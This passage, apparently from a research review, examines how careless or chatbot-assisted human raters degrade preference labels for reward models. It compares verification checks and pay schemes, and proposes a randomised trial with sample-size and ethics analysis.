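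Random clicks also shrink the score differences that a reward model learns. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 90 per cent preference puts one answer 2.20 points ahead of the other. If 20 per cent of clicks are random, that preference appears as 82 per cent and the lead shrinks by almost a third, to 1.52. A 60 per cent preference appears as 58 per cent, and its lead shrinks by a fifth. The lead shrinks most when raters nearly all agree. If 99 per cent of careful raters reject a dangerous answer, only 89 per cent of the labels reject it, and the safer answer's lead shrinks by more than half. The reward model still ranks the answers correctly, but it underestimates how much worse the dangerous one is.

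Gao and colleagues measured how wrong labels affect finished models. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, flipped a chosen share of the preferences and trained a smaller model on them. They then counted how often its answers beat those it gave before this training. Another 10 percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points when under 30 per cent of labels were wrong, but by 20 to 30 points when over 40 per cent were. Training still helped with 45 per cent of the labels wrong.

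In the example above, halving random clicks cuts mismatches from 30 to 27.5 per cent. Based on Gao and colleagues' results, that would improve the win rate by less than 2.5 points. Extra care would matter much more if the dataset were already close to useless.

More data can compensate for random errors. Im and Li prove that, in a simplified model where every comparison has a correct answer, training still gives nearly perfect results if the share of wrong labels is below one half by a certain margin. That margin shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log N / N), where N is the number of labels, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 labels reduces it by almost two-thirds. A dataset needs more labels when its two kinds of example are harder to tell apart.

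When opinion is almost evenly split, the information in a label is proportional to (1 − s)², where s is the share of clicks that are random. Cutting that share from 20 to 10 per cent multiplies the information by (0.9 / 0.8)², or 1.27, which is worth as much as collecting 27 per cent more labels. In the tumour-cell experiment, telling recruits the purpose of the work raised output per recruit by 23 per cent, with about the same accuracy per label. By this measure, a message that only makes raters do more work could be almost as valuable as one that halves their random clicks. But the company has to pay for the extra labels, and labels from the same people add less information than labels from new ones.

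### Experts, repeated questions and gold questions

Liu, Wang and colleagues compare two ways to find out how careful a rater is. As before, a stands for the rater's level of care. One check is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the two agree. If a careful rater would choose the first answer with probability p and the expert would choose it with probability q, they agree with probability

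½ + 2a(p − ½)(q − ½).

When raters and experts both split 75 to 25 on a pair of responses, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert only 62.5 per cent of the time, and a rater who guesses on a fifth of comparisons agrees 60 per cent of the time. An employer would need a great many checks to detect the difference.

Real datasets also contain clearer pairs, which make checking easier. Even so, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that an ideal check would need 100 to 500 labels per rater on three of the four datasets they examined. A rater might produce 1,000 labels a week, so the expert would have to redo a large part of the work. The researchers point out that a company with that many expert hours could have the experts label the data instead, though it would then have to check the experts' labels.

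Their alternative is to show raters some comparisons twice. If a careful rater changes their mind with probability δ/2, the two labels agree with probability

½ + a(1 − δ)/2.

This check compares each rater's choices only with their own, so it does not penalise unusual tastes. It works well if careful people rarely change their minds, which Liu, Wang and colleagues assume. But the ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68 per cent of their choices after three days. If all ten were fully careful, the check would be much weaker than Liu, Wang and colleagues hope.

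A third option is to use gold questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude from their theory that these should have near-certain answers and look like the rest of the work. They suggest taking the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, then having people remove any that are unsuitable. In most cases across six preference datasets, the reward model's choice matched the existing label for more than 90 per cent of the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident.

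The table compares these checks. The last column shows how many checks are needed so that the rater who guesses on a fifth of comparisons passes only 5 per cent of the time, while the fully careful rater passes at least 80 per cent.

| Check | Fully careful rater passes | Rater who guesses on a fifth passes | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, on pairs that split people 75–25 | 62.5% | 60% | About 2,400 |
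| Repeat, if careful raters repeat 68% of choices | 68% | 64.4% | About 1,100 |
| Repeat, if careful raters repeat 95% of choices | 95% | 86% | About 70 |
| Gold question that careful raters always get right | 100% | 90% | About 30 |

Gold questions perform best, but they measure care only on easy pairs. A rater who reads the easy pairs carefully and guesses on the difficult ones would pass them all. Repeated questions also cover difficult pairs, but they miss raters who use a consistent shortcut, such as always choosing the longer answer. Swapping the order of the answers the second time would at least expose raters who always choose the one on the left.

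In Liu, Cai and colleagues' experiment, 90 raters could each earn a bonus of half the base payment by answering both check questions correctly. Raters who passed ordinary-looking gold questions were 92.2 per cent accurate on the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1 per cent for those who failed. When the check question told raters which response to select, those who passed were 90.3 per cent accurate, compared with 83.3 per cent for those who failed.

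The researchers conclude that ordinary-looking questions are better at identifying careful raters. The gap between passing and failing raters was wider with these questions, at 11.1 points compared with 7.0, but the sample was small. If ten of the 45 raters in each group failed, chance would typically move the difference between those two gaps by about 7 points. Two questions are also too few to catch occasional carelessness, since a rater who guesses on a fifth of comparisons has an 81 per cent chance of passing both. Liu, Cai and colleagues themselves recommend at least a few tens of gold questions.

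Their experiment also shows how a safety message could raise raters' scores without making them more careful. The raters had to choose the safer response, and in most of the published pairs one response declines or discourages a harmful request while the other helps with it. A rater who had just read that the work was about AI safety could score well by skimming for refusals. To measure care separately from a shift toward cautious labels, a company would need gold questions on which the more cautious answer is sometimes wrong.

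### Paying for care that nobody can see

A company can't see directly how much care raters take, so it can reward care only through whatever check it has. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare two simple contracts, one that pays a fixed bonus to raters who reach a pass mark and one that pays in proportion to the share of checks passed. They measure how far each falls short of an ideal arrangement in which the company can see care directly.

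With n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n under proportional pay and 1/√(n log n) under the fixed bonus. Going from 100 checks to 400 would therefore divide the shortfall by 4 under proportional pay, but only by about 2.3 under the bonus. The researchers prove that no other contract improves on the 1/n rate.

The fixed bonus does worse because it rewards extra care only near the pass mark. A rater comfortably above the mark can relax and still get the bonus. As the check becomes more precise, the rater can safely stay closer to the mark. Liu, Cai and colleagues extend this result to a wider class of checks. They contrast it with ordinary statistical tests, where the chance of a wrong verdict falls exponentially as the sample grows. The chance falls much more slowly when raters know about the test, because they can respond by easing off.

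Both results depend on raters disliking uncertain pay. Raters who cared only about their average earnings would need no extra pay for the risk, and proportional pay could reach the ideal with any number of checks.

A weaker check also requires a larger bonus. In the earlier invented example, extra care costs the rater 8 cents a label at a care level of 0.8. The label's usefulness supplies 2 cents of motivation, so the bonus has to supply the other 6. With the expert check, judging every label carefully instead of guessing raises the pass rate by only 12.5 points, from 50 to 62.5 per cent. Pay proportional to the pass rate would therefore have to offer 6 / 0.125, or 48 cents, a label at a perfect pass rate. The table repeats the calculation for the other checks, and for a purpose frame that raises the motivation from usefulness from 2 cents to 4.

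| Check | Bonus needed with no stated purpose | Bonus needed with a purpose frame |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, on pairs that split people 75–25 | 48 cents | 32 cents |
| Repeat, if careful raters repeat 68% of choices | 33 cents | 22 cents |
| Repeat, if careful raters repeat 95% of choices | 13 cents | 9 cents |
| Gold question that careful raters always get right | 12 cents | 8 cents |

Telling raters what their labels are for saves 16 cents with the weakest check and 4 cents with the strongest. So if this makes raters more careful, it should save the most where careful work is hardest to verify. But the calculation assumes that more motivated raters take more care, and in the tumour-cell experiment they seemed mostly to label more images.

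Large bonuses on weak checks also reward luck. A rater who guessed on every comparison would pass half of the expert's checks and collect 24 of the 48 cents. The company could reduce the base payment to compensate, but not below zero.

### Removing suspect labels afterwards

A company can also wait until the labels arrive and remove the ones that look wrong. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of doing this on four preference datasets. They trained the same chatbot on the original and the cleaned data, then scored its answers with a separate reward model.

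Filtering with a committee of six reward models gave the highest average scores on all four datasets. The researchers removed a pair when more than half of the committee preferred the rejected answer. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, this raised the average score from 6.3 to 8.5. Reversing the suspect labels instead lowered it to 3.2. Evidently, either the committee was wrong about many labels, or the answers in those pairs were too close for either label to be reliable.

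Cleaning preference data is hard for the same reason as checking it, which is that a reward model can't distinguish an unusual preference from a careless click. Removing both makes the remaining labels more consistent but less representative. Scoring the result with another reward model could also overstate how well the method works, since reward models may have biases in common that people don't share.

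### Bonuses and clearer instructions

*Bias in the Loop* tested how pay and instructions affect accuracy on a task with known correct answers. In the experiment, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers varied whether people who rejected a figure had to enter the right one, whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10 per cent would receive a bonus. They scored accuracy on the remaining seven figures.

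The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy. However, it was only 75 pence on top of £1.95, and only one person in ten would get it, so it was worth 7.5 pence to someone with an average chance. Trying harder may also have helped little on this task, because it does not necessarily help someone who has not understood a rule. People caught 82 per cent of figures with mistyped or invented digits, but 31 per cent of errors they could find only by applying the reporting rules.

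Requiring people to enter the right figure made them reject fewer of the AI's suggestions, apparently to save effort. Preference labels could have a similar problem if, for example, raters had to explain their choice only when they picked the less cautious answer. People's attitudes to AI predicted their accuracy better than the bonus did. Sceptics were better at correcting the AI's suggestions, but that advantage may not carry over to comparing two answers.

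Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested a larger bonus alongside clearer instructions. They asked 307 people on Prolific to label 100 photographs of building entrances as accessible or inaccessible to wheelchair users. One group got detailed rules, for example that a ramp must have a handrail. Another got incomplete rules, and a third got only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Half of each group could earn £3 on top of £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were correct.

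| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| General standard | 74.9% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| Detailed rules | 85.6% |
| No bonus | 78.2% |
| Bonus | 80.1% |

Detailed rules raised accuracy by almost 11 points over the general standard, while the bonus raised it by about 2. People offered the bonus took 27 per cent longer over each photograph, and those given detailed rules took 15 per cent longer than those given the general standard. The bonus was a real incentive, since by the binomial formula someone who improved from 75 to 80 per cent accuracy would raise their chance of earning it from 53 to 68 per cent, an expected gain of about 46 pence.

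The scoring partly explains why people given detailed rules did better. A researcher had labelled the photographs using those same rules, so people given the general standard lost marks for breaking rules they had never seen. Someone who judged a gentle ramp without a handrail accessible may have looked as carefully as someone who had the rules. The rules taught people the employer's definition, but the experiment cannot show whether they also made people more careful.

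Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen argue in *Better pay, clearer guidance* (2025) that AI developers have an economic reason to invest in instructions and pay, because more accurate labels can produce better systems. For preference labels, this argument supports detailed rules only when the company has a standard to teach raters.

Telling raters what their labels are for seems to have a modest effect on accuracy compared with these measures. In the tumour-cell experiment, it raised accuracy by an estimated 0.7 points averaged over labels and 2.5 points averaged over workers, while saying that the labels would be discarded lowered accuracy by about 7 points averaged over labels. The gain is similar in size to that from the £3 bonus, and adding a sentence of explanation costs almost nothing. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but a company with unclear instructions would probably gain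 more by fixing those first.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater who wants to avoid the work can now paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict instead of clicking at random. How many do this is unknown. The available evidence covers written responses. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from online workers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The paper also cites an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of crowdworkers rely on language models to produce text, and a study in which 34 per cent of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions.

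Raters may use models less often for preference labels than for writing tasks, because clicking takes less effort than writing. But the rate could also be higher, because reading two long answers is tedious and a verdict copied from a model is harder to spot than copied text. The researchers who had noticed model use most often cited an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion. A preference label has no writing style to check, and a rater can hide a fast completion by waiting before clicking.

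The usual checks would also miss most raters who use a chatbot. A chatbot should do well on gold questions, particularly if the company chose them because a reward model scored one response far above the other. It may also give the same verdict on repeated pairs more often than a person would. Comparing raters with experts would not help much, since Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as the voters agreed with one another. A company that paid bonuses for passing such checks could be paying raters to use a chatbot. Stricter checks might encourage this by making random clicking riskier.

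Copied verdicts can do more damage than random clicks because raters who use the same chatbot share its biases. Zheng and colleagues found that two of the three models they tested as judges usually preferred an answer padded with repetition to the shorter original. Current models may have different habits, but the arithmetic is the same for any shared bias. Suppose people are evenly split between a long and a short answer, and 30 per cent of raters copy a chatbot that prefers the long one. The labels will show

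0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 100% = 65%

in favour of the long answer. Random clicks would have left the split at 50–50.

Among respondents to the survey who had expected workers to use models in written tasks and had taken precautions, about two-thirds had used warnings and a third had disabled copying and pasting. Velutharambath and colleagues say that the effect of warnings is hard to assess, and that a warning could give workers the idea of using a model.

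No experiment in the survey tested whether telling raters what their labels are for would reduce their use of chatbots. A general statement that the work makes AI safer gives raters little reason to avoid a chatbot. Someone who wants to help might even consult one because they think it is a better judge of safety. It seems more promising to explain that the company is trying to learn what people prefer, and that a copied verdict shows only what a chatbot prefers. That gives a conscientious rater a reason to do the reading, but it would probably have little effect on someone who wants to finish quickly and knows that the company can't tell the difference.

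## An experiment that would test this on preference labels

One trial could fill most of the gaps left by the earlier experiments. Researchers would recruit raters for an ordinary job comparing chatbot answers and randomly vary a few sentences telling them what will happen to their choices.

### Five groups

| Group | What raters read about use | What raters read about checks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety purpose | Their choices will help train a chatbot to avoid dangerous answers | Their bonus depends on a check |
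| Product purpose | Their choices will help train a chatbot for everyday use | Their bonus depends on a check |
| No context | Nothing | Their bonus depends on a check |
| Unused but checked | The researchers will delete their choices, and no AI will learn from them | Their bonus depends on a check |
| Unused and unchecked | The researchers will delete their choices, and no AI will learn from them | Nobody will check, and the bonus is fixed |

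The check uses 50 gold questions, and raters in the first four groups earn 4 cents for each one they get right. Raters in the last group get a flat $1.40, the amount a rater with 70 per cent accuracy would earn in the other groups, so the main difference in pay is whether it depends on accuracy, rather than the amount.

Comparing the product group with the no-context group measures the effect of stating a purpose. Comparing the safety group with the product group measures the added effect of a safety purpose, since both groups know that a chatbot will learn from their labels. The tumour-cell experiment combined the effects of pointless work and unchecked work, which comparing the two unused groups would separate. If accuracy were 70 per cent with no context, 68 per cent in the unused but checked group and 63 per cent in the unused and unchecked group, pointlessness would account for 2 percentage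 points of the loss and the missing check for 5.

No group combines a stated purpose with no check, so the trial could miss a benefit that appears only when nobody is checking. A sixth group would cover that case and add about a fifth to the cost.

### From the invitation to the last question

Every rater should see the same invitation and accept the job before the software assigns them to a group, so that the message cannot affect who applies, as it may have on Zooniverse. Raters then do ten practice comparisons before they see any message, so that the researchers can measure how careful and cautious each person already is.

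The message needs a comprehension question because players who skipped the details about AI training behaved much like players who were told nothing. Each rater answers one question about what they have just read and sees the text again after a wrong answer. The no-context group answers a question about the instructions, so that no group faces an extra hurdle like the one the tumour-cell discard group faced. Raters who keep answering incorrectly stay in the analysis because removing them could make the groups differ.

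Raters should also estimate how likely it is that someone will use their choices, and how likely it is that someone will check them. Chandler and Kapelner would have preferred to ask about meaning right after the message, but they asked at the end because asking earlier would have revealed the experiment. Here, a random fifth of each group could answer right after the message and the rest at the end, so that the answers include some raters who quit before the end.

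The main task is 80 comparisons: the 50 gold questions, 20 pairs on which careful people disagree, and 10 repeats with the answers in the opposite order. Raters can then do extra comparisons for a fixed fee each. Measuring accuracy only on the first 80 prevents a few prolific raters from dominating the result. All of this should fit in one session, because in *Bias in the Loop* only 39 per cent of the people who completed a survey did the labelling task a week later.

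### Measuring care separately from caution

A rater participates if they complete at least one comparison after the message. The analysis of participation and volume should include every assigned rater, with anyone who leaves immediately scored as zero on both.

Accuracy should come from two equal sets of gold questions. In one set the more cautious answer is right, as when the other answer explains how to mix dangerous chemicals. In the other it is wrong, as when it refuses to explain how to boil an egg. If A is accuracy on the first set and B is accuracy on the second, then

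care = (A + B) / 2 and lean towards caution = (A − B) / 2.

Suppose raters with no stated purpose get 80 per cent right on both sets, and raters who read about safety get 88 per cent right on the first set and 72 per cent on the second. Average accuracy is still 80 per cent, but the lean has risen from 0 to 8 points. A trial that used only the first set would show an 8-point gain in accuracy.

The 20 disputed pairs show whether the lean extends to questions without a right answer. On these pairs, raters who are only taking more care could appear more cautious. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that raters who scored similar prompts inconsistently gave harm scores about 13 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 100, than more consistent raters. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A safety message that made raters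 more consistent might therefore raise their harm ratings without changing their standards. A rise in caution with no change in consistency or accuracy would be clearer evidence of label shift.

Raters should also record how strongly they prefer an answer, to help the researchers interpret the repeated pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same side again for 74 per cent of their strong preferences and 59 per cent of their slight ones. If a message leads raters to call more preferences strong, the researchers should compare repeat choices across all pairs, so that they don't mistake a change in how raters describe their preferences for a change in consistency.

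The last outcome is how well a reward model trained on each group's labels predicts choices outside its training data. This doesn't require a huge dataset. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reached 72.8 per cent accuracy from 291 clear preferences by fitting a simple model to 12 features of each pair. It tested the model only on people whose labels were not used in training, and this trial should do the same.

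The researchers should give every model the same two tests, one on new gold questions and one on choices by no-context raters whose labels were not used to train any of the models. Testing each model on its own group's labels would hide a shift, because a model trained on cautious labels will predict other cautious labels well. A model that does well on the gold questions but badly on the no-context raters' choices was probably trained on careful labels that express a different preference. Each group produces only one model, so the researchers would need to retrain it on many random resamples of the group's raters to see how much its score varies by chance.

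### How many raters

Suppose the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 65 and 70 per cent accuracy, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If every label were independent, each group would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370 labels.

The first bracket depends on the chosen significance level and chance of detecting the effect, the second on the random variation in right and wrong answers, and the denominator on the size of the effect.

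The total must then allow for clustering, as with the parasite counts. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) describes a correction for equal-sized clusters that multiplies the total by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of labels per rater and ρ is again the correlation within a rater. With 50 gold questions per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, so each group needs about 4,700 labels, or 95 raters.

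A 2-point effect takes far more labels to detect, because the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect. Distinguishing 68 from 70 per cent takes about 8,400 independent labels per group, or 29,000 after the correction.

| Correlation within a rater | Raters per group, 65% against 70% | Raters per group, 68% against 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 68 | 415 |
| 0.05 | 95 | 579 |
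| 0.10 | 163 | 991 |
| 0.20 | 297 | 1,813 |

The correlation of 0.05 is a guess. *Bias in the Loop* used a multiplier of 1.25 in its planning, which implies a correlation of about 0.03 with ten labels per person, but the tumour-cell data suggested a much higher one for whole images. A pilot with a few dozen raters would give a rough estimate. Adjusting for raters' results on the practice comparisons should lower the correlation. Rutterford and colleagues note that adjusting for an earlier measurement of the same outcome is arguably the best way to do this.

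Doubling the gold questions to 100 per rater would only reduce the raters needed per group from 95 to 82, while nearly doubling the labels to pay for. Letting raters choose how many labels to do would increase the number of raters needed. In the tumour-cell experiment, the standard deviation of the number of images per worker was about 1.1 times the average. With that much variation around an average of 50 labels, the trial would need 178 raters per group instead of 95. This estimate uses the correction for unequal cluster sizes (here, labels per rater) in *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, a plan for a stroke study.

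Choosing clearer gold questions would reduce the number of raters needed by far more, although clear questions don't detect guessing on hard pairs. In the earlier example, careful raters got 75 per cent of the gold questions right, and halving random clicks raised accuracy from 70 to 72.5 per cent, which takes 355 raters per group to detect. If careful raters got 95 per cent right, halving random clicks would raise accuracy from 86 to 90.5 per cent, which takes 56 raters per group to detect.

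Requiring a p-value below 0.0125 for each of the four main comparisons, to allow for chance findings, would raise the number of raters needed per group from 95 to 135 for a 5-point effect, and from 579 to 823 for a 2-point effect. If the answers are short enough for raters to compare each pair in about 40 seconds, the practice and main task take an hour. At $16 an hour plus the bonus, five groups would cost about $12,000 for the smaller trial and $72,000 for the larger, before platform fees and any extra comparisons. The smaller trial could detect a loss like the 7 points in the tumour-cell discard group, but would probably miss a gain of 1 or 2 points from a stated purpose.

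### People who leave after reading the message

Zhou and Fishbach (2016) found in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web* that dropout in online experiments is common and often differs between conditions. Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less* describes one of their examples, in which 36 per cent of the people asked to justify their position on gun control quit, while nobody quit the comparison group. Most of those who quit opposed gun control, so asking people to justify their position seemed to make them more supportive of gun control.

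Zhou and Fishbach roughly halved dropout by telling people how important it was to finish and asking for a written commitment. Doing the same here would spoil the trial, because telling raters that finishing matters gives them a purpose. Raising pay is safer. Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik (2023), in *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research*, randomly varied pay and instructions for 225 people on Prolific. Doubling the advertised rate from $7.25 to $14.50 an hour cut dropout from 44 to 24 per cent among people given minimal instructions. Extra instructions like Zhou and Fishbach's had no significant effect.

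The researchers can't measure accuracy in people who leave, so they should report Lee bounds on the difference in accuracy, a range that allows for different kinds of people having left. Suppose 90 per cent of the no-context group stay and 84 per cent of the unused but checked group do. The method assumes that the discouraging message made some people leave but didn't make anyone stay who would otherwise have left. About 6.7 per cent of those who stayed in the no-context group would then have left if they had read the other message. Nobody knows who they are, so the researchers remove the most accurate 6.7 per cent and recalculate the difference, then put them back and do the same with the least accurate.

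With 50 gold questions each and a correlation of 0.05, raters' scores would have a standard deviation of about 12 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, a measured loss of 5 points could mean a true loss of about 3.3 to 6.7 points. If only 75 per cent of the unused group stay, that range widens to 1.4 to 8.6 points, and a measured loss of 2 points could mean anything from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 1.6.

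This problem occurs in real trials. *Good Question!* (2026), a field experiment on positive feedback, had to trim 6 per cent of one group, after which the range for that group's small effects included zero. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), trimming 29 per cent of the control group turned an estimated gain of 0.77 on one task into a range from −1.58 to +1.90.

The assumption behind the bounds, which *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) sets out formally, is doubtful for the unused and unchecked group. Some people may leave because the work is pointless, while others who would have left stay for easy money. Dropout rates could then be equal across groups even though different kinds of people remain. Researchers can also use the practice comparisons here, to check whether the people who stayed in each group were equally careful before they read anything.

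### Making the messages true

Chandler and Kapelner's discard message was false, since they kept and analysed the labels. They say a study like theirs needs an ethics board to waive advance consent, and they advise researchers to explain the deception only after collecting all the data, because workers talk to each other.

A rater who hears a false claim about AI safety has also been deceived, even if the claim is pleasant and they lose no money. They may have accepted duller work, or looked at distressing answers for longer, for a benefit that does not exist.

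The rules on deception vary:

- Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials* reproduce the American Psychological Association's ethics code, which allows deception only when the study has significant value and no honest alternative is feasible. Researchers must explain the deception by the end of data collection at the latest, and let participants withdraw their data. According to APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, a conference programme, the association was revising the code in August 2026.
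- United States rules published by the Department of Health and Human Services (2020) exempt some brief, harmless experiments from their main requirements. A study that deceives people about its nature or purpose loses this exemption unless they agree beforehand to be unaware or misled.
- Prolific's *Can I run studies that deceive participants?* requires researchers to recruit only people who have opted in to deception and to explain everything at the end, including to people who leave early.
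- ESSEXLab (2023), a laboratory at the University of Essex, bans deception outright.

An honest version of this trial looks feasible, so the code's condition would be hard to meet. The researchers could make both purpose messages true by arranging for a developer to use the same labels for a safety filter and an everyday chatbot. One group would read about the filter, another about the chatbot, and the no-context group about neither.

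The promise to discard labels is harder to keep, because the researchers need to measure the raters' work. Software could score the answers during the session, keep only each rater's totals, such as the number of gold questions answered correctly, and then delete the choices. Those totals would be enough to compare accuracy, consistency and caution between groups. Training a reward model would require the individual choices, and using them would break the promise, so that outcome would cover only the first three groups.

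"Nobody will check" also needs careful wording, since software that counts right answers is a kind of check. Raters in that group could read that no person will see their choices, that their choices won't affect their pay, and that the study keeps anonymous totals. Every group should read about the totals. This gives all the work a small research purpose, so the trial would probably underestimate the effect of work having no purpose at all.

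Prolific counts deliberately withholding information about a study's purpose as deception, even if every message is true. The consent form could tell raters that the researchers will explain the full purpose at the end, and that everything they read before then is true. The second promise also matters for the results, because raters who expect to be misled may not believe that their choices will improve safety or will be deleted.

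The researchers must pay raters in every group, including those whose choices they delete. Prolific sets a minimum of $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. It cites research suggesting that a 30-minute study should pay about $16 to avoid attracting a narrower range of people. By default, people who leave early receive nothing. Since one of these messages may make them leave, the researchers should pay them a bonus for the time they spent.
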